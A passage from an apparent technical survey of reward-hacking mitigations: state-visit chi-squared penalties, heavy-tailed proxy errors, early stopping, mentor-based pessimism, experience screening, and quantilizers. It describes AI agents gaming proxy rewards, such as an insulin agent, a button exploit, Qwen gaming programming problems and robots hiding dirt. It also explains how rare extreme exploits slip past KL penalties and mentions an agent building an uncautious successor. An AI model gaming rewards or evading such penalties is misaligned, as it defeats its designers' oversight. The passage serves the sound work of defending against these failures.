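Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures distance from the reference policy in the wrong way. It compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations over a long task. In their insulin simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

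They compare visit counts instead, rescaled as shares of each policy's time and written μ for the new policy and μ₀ for the reference. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. Suppose an agent spends 10 percent of its time on an exploit. If the reference policy spends 0.1 percent of its time on it, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. If the reference policy spends only 0.001 percent, KL rises to just 0.83, while chi-squared rises to about 1,000.

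This distance gives a guarantee for any proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, suggests thinking of that policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the proxy. Let r be the correlation, and let G_P and G_T be the new policy's gains over the reference in proxy and true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

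$$G_T \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_P - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, a chi-squared divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At a divergence of 9, the lower bound is −0.375, so the agent could be worse than the reference policy. If the agent enters a situation that the reference policy never reaches, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

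The table gives the true reward with each type of penalty, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Reference policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

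Basing the penalty on visited states clearly helped, especially with insulin. The case for chi-squared over KL is weaker, because in the COVID simulation a KL penalty on visited states scored −10.24, better than either penalty in the table. These results also use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires the true reward.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely to prevent gaming when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. If true value has light tails, these policies are no better than the reference.

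For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A policy could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent. This would add at least 10 points to the average proxy score and produce a KL divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead raised the chance of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, it would also add at least 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. A policy can use a more extreme exploit less often for the same gain, so it incurs a smaller KL penalty.

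A chi-squared penalty on the same outputs instead rises from about 100,000 for the first policy to 100 million for the second. This depends on the errors having finite variance. With even heavier tails, chi-squared would fail in the same way as KL. A quantilizer's cap doesn't depend on proxy scores, so an enormous score can't raise an exploit's probability above it.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty works well, and relaxing it allows true value to grow without limit. To check whether a real reward model had extreme errors that an agent could exploit, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that it overrated. Using the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02, too little to justify the divergence. Their search couldn't rule out better exploits.

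A designer can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Stopping early

If true reward rises and then falls during training, a designer could stop at the peak, but finding the peak seems to require measuring the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that needs only an upper bound on how wrong the proxy is.

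Each policy is a point given by its visit counts, as in the three-action triangle. With more states and actions, the points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves the policy's point in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. Once the point reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

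Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true direction is at most φ + θ, so the true reward must still be rising while that sum is below 90 degrees. The designer can measure the proxy gain per unit of movement, and should stop training when it drops below sin θ times its highest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, that threshold is half the highest rate.

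The rule prevented true reward from falling in every experiment, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to stop as soon as any true reward consistent with θ might fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates θ, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't fall.

### Pessimism with a safe mentor

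The methods so far limit an agent everywhere, even in situations it understands well. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead proposes an agent that is cautious only about novelty. The agent maximises expected reward most of the time but hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a person, when its prospects look doubtful.

Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts with the belief that they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from something new and a great deal to lose. If it thinks there is a probability p that rewards will be −L from now on, the most it can expect is

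$$1 - (L + 1)\,p$$

The mentor takes over when the expected value drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from its mentors' actions.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it is noticeably worse grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that if L is large enough, the optimising part of the agent will never be the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. So if no mentor would ever cause a particular disaster, neither will the agent. Each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the disaster doubles the L needed.

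The proofs assume that the agent's beliefs give some weight to the true environment. The agent considers every computable environment, so nobody can run it, although Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it would avoid a superhuman achievement that no mentor could produce. It might also build a successor without the same caution, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

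Pessimism is harder without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either act or safely abstain. If every situation is very different from what the agent already knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling. It proves that pessimism improves the selected answers, but only in a simplified model that the paper calls unrealistic.

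### Screening what the agent learns from

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can suppress honest improvement along with gaming. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy score of 10, an improved honest policy scores 30 at a distance of 4, and an exploit scores 100 at a distance of 5. The honest policy beats the exploit only if the penalty per unit of distance is above 70, but it beats the reference policy only if that penalty is below 5, so no penalty makes the honest policy the best choice.

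*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an algorithm meant to avoid this trade-off by screening the experiences an agent learns from. When the agent gets an unexpected reward, the algorithm simulates two short courses of further training, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

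In one test, an agent has to push a box upwards, but a faulty button gives it 5 points for moves that push the box down. An agent that learns from the button ends up pressing it repeatedly. The algorithm rejects the experience because its current estimate, which comes from a version of the world without the button, gives this behaviour a low score.

If the estimate for each policy is off by at most ε, accepting an experience can reduce true performance by at most 2ε relative to leaving it out. The algorithm also never rejects an experience that would improve true performance by more than 2ε. These guarantees apply to one decision at a time, so small losses could still accumulate.

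Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary agents gamed the proxy. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The researchers also checked whether a penalty for leaving the reference policy could have worked in the gridworlds. They tried 16 combinations of world, policy type and distance measure, with ten runs each. In nine of these combinations, the honest policy never ranked first in any run, whatever the penalty weight. This evidence is indirect because they calculated the rankings from finished policies and didn't train agents with the penalty.

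The method depends heavily on clean starting data, and without it the agent gamed as much as an ordinary one. A simpler agent skipped the screening and kept using the reward estimate from the clean data. It did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit probably comes from the data. The screening mattered where that estimate contained errors. For the gridworlds, the researchers got clean data by building versions without the exploit, which requires knowing what the exploit is. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the exploit.

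The method also doesn't prevent exploits that already score well under the estimate. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't have stopped the CoastRunners boat if hitting targets had scored well under the learned estimate.

### Compared with removing actions

Mild optimisation and removing actions require different knowledge in advance, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What the agent loses | If the trusted behaviour contains an exploit |
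|---|---|---|---|
| Removing actions | A list of the actions that exploits need | Honest uses of those actions | Exploits that need a removed action stay impossible |
| Quantilizer | A base distribution with low average harm | Good strategies that the distribution rarely includes | The exploit can become 1/q times as common |
| Reference-policy penalty | A good reference policy and a penalty weight | Improvements far from the reference | The penalty for using the exploit is small |
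| Pessimism with a mentor | A mentor that is always safe | Achievements that are new to every mentor | The agent may repeat what a mentor has done |
| Screening experiences | Starting data without gaming | Mainly computing time | The reward estimate may approve the exploit |

The weak point of mild optimisation is its reliance on trusted behaviour. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and for language models this is a practical problem. The small Qwen model that Wong, Engels and Nanda studied gamed 0.09 percent of programming problems before training. A 0.1-quantilizer based on it would game at most 0.9 percent, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 9 percent. But if a model already games 10 percent of its tasks and its exploits always get the top scores, a 0.1-quantilizer based on it would game every task. Reasoning models that have already learned to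 game would therefore be a poor source of trusted behaviour.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects general limits on the amount of optimisation because they restrict all of an agent's planning equally, so their benefits are unlikely to justify the lost performance. It is more favourable to short planning horizons, as in MONA. Removing an action can reduce performance much less. Osei's cleaning robot would clean just as well without "cover", while a quantilizer based on people who occasionally cover dirt would still cover some and would clean less well than the best honest policy. But a quantilizer would also limit the exploit that removing "cover" can't prevent, picking up dirt and keeping it, as long as the people it imitates rarely do that.

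Designers can also combine the two approaches. If removing a few dangerous actions eliminates 90 percent of the harm in a base distribution, the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer falls from 0.01 to about 0.001.
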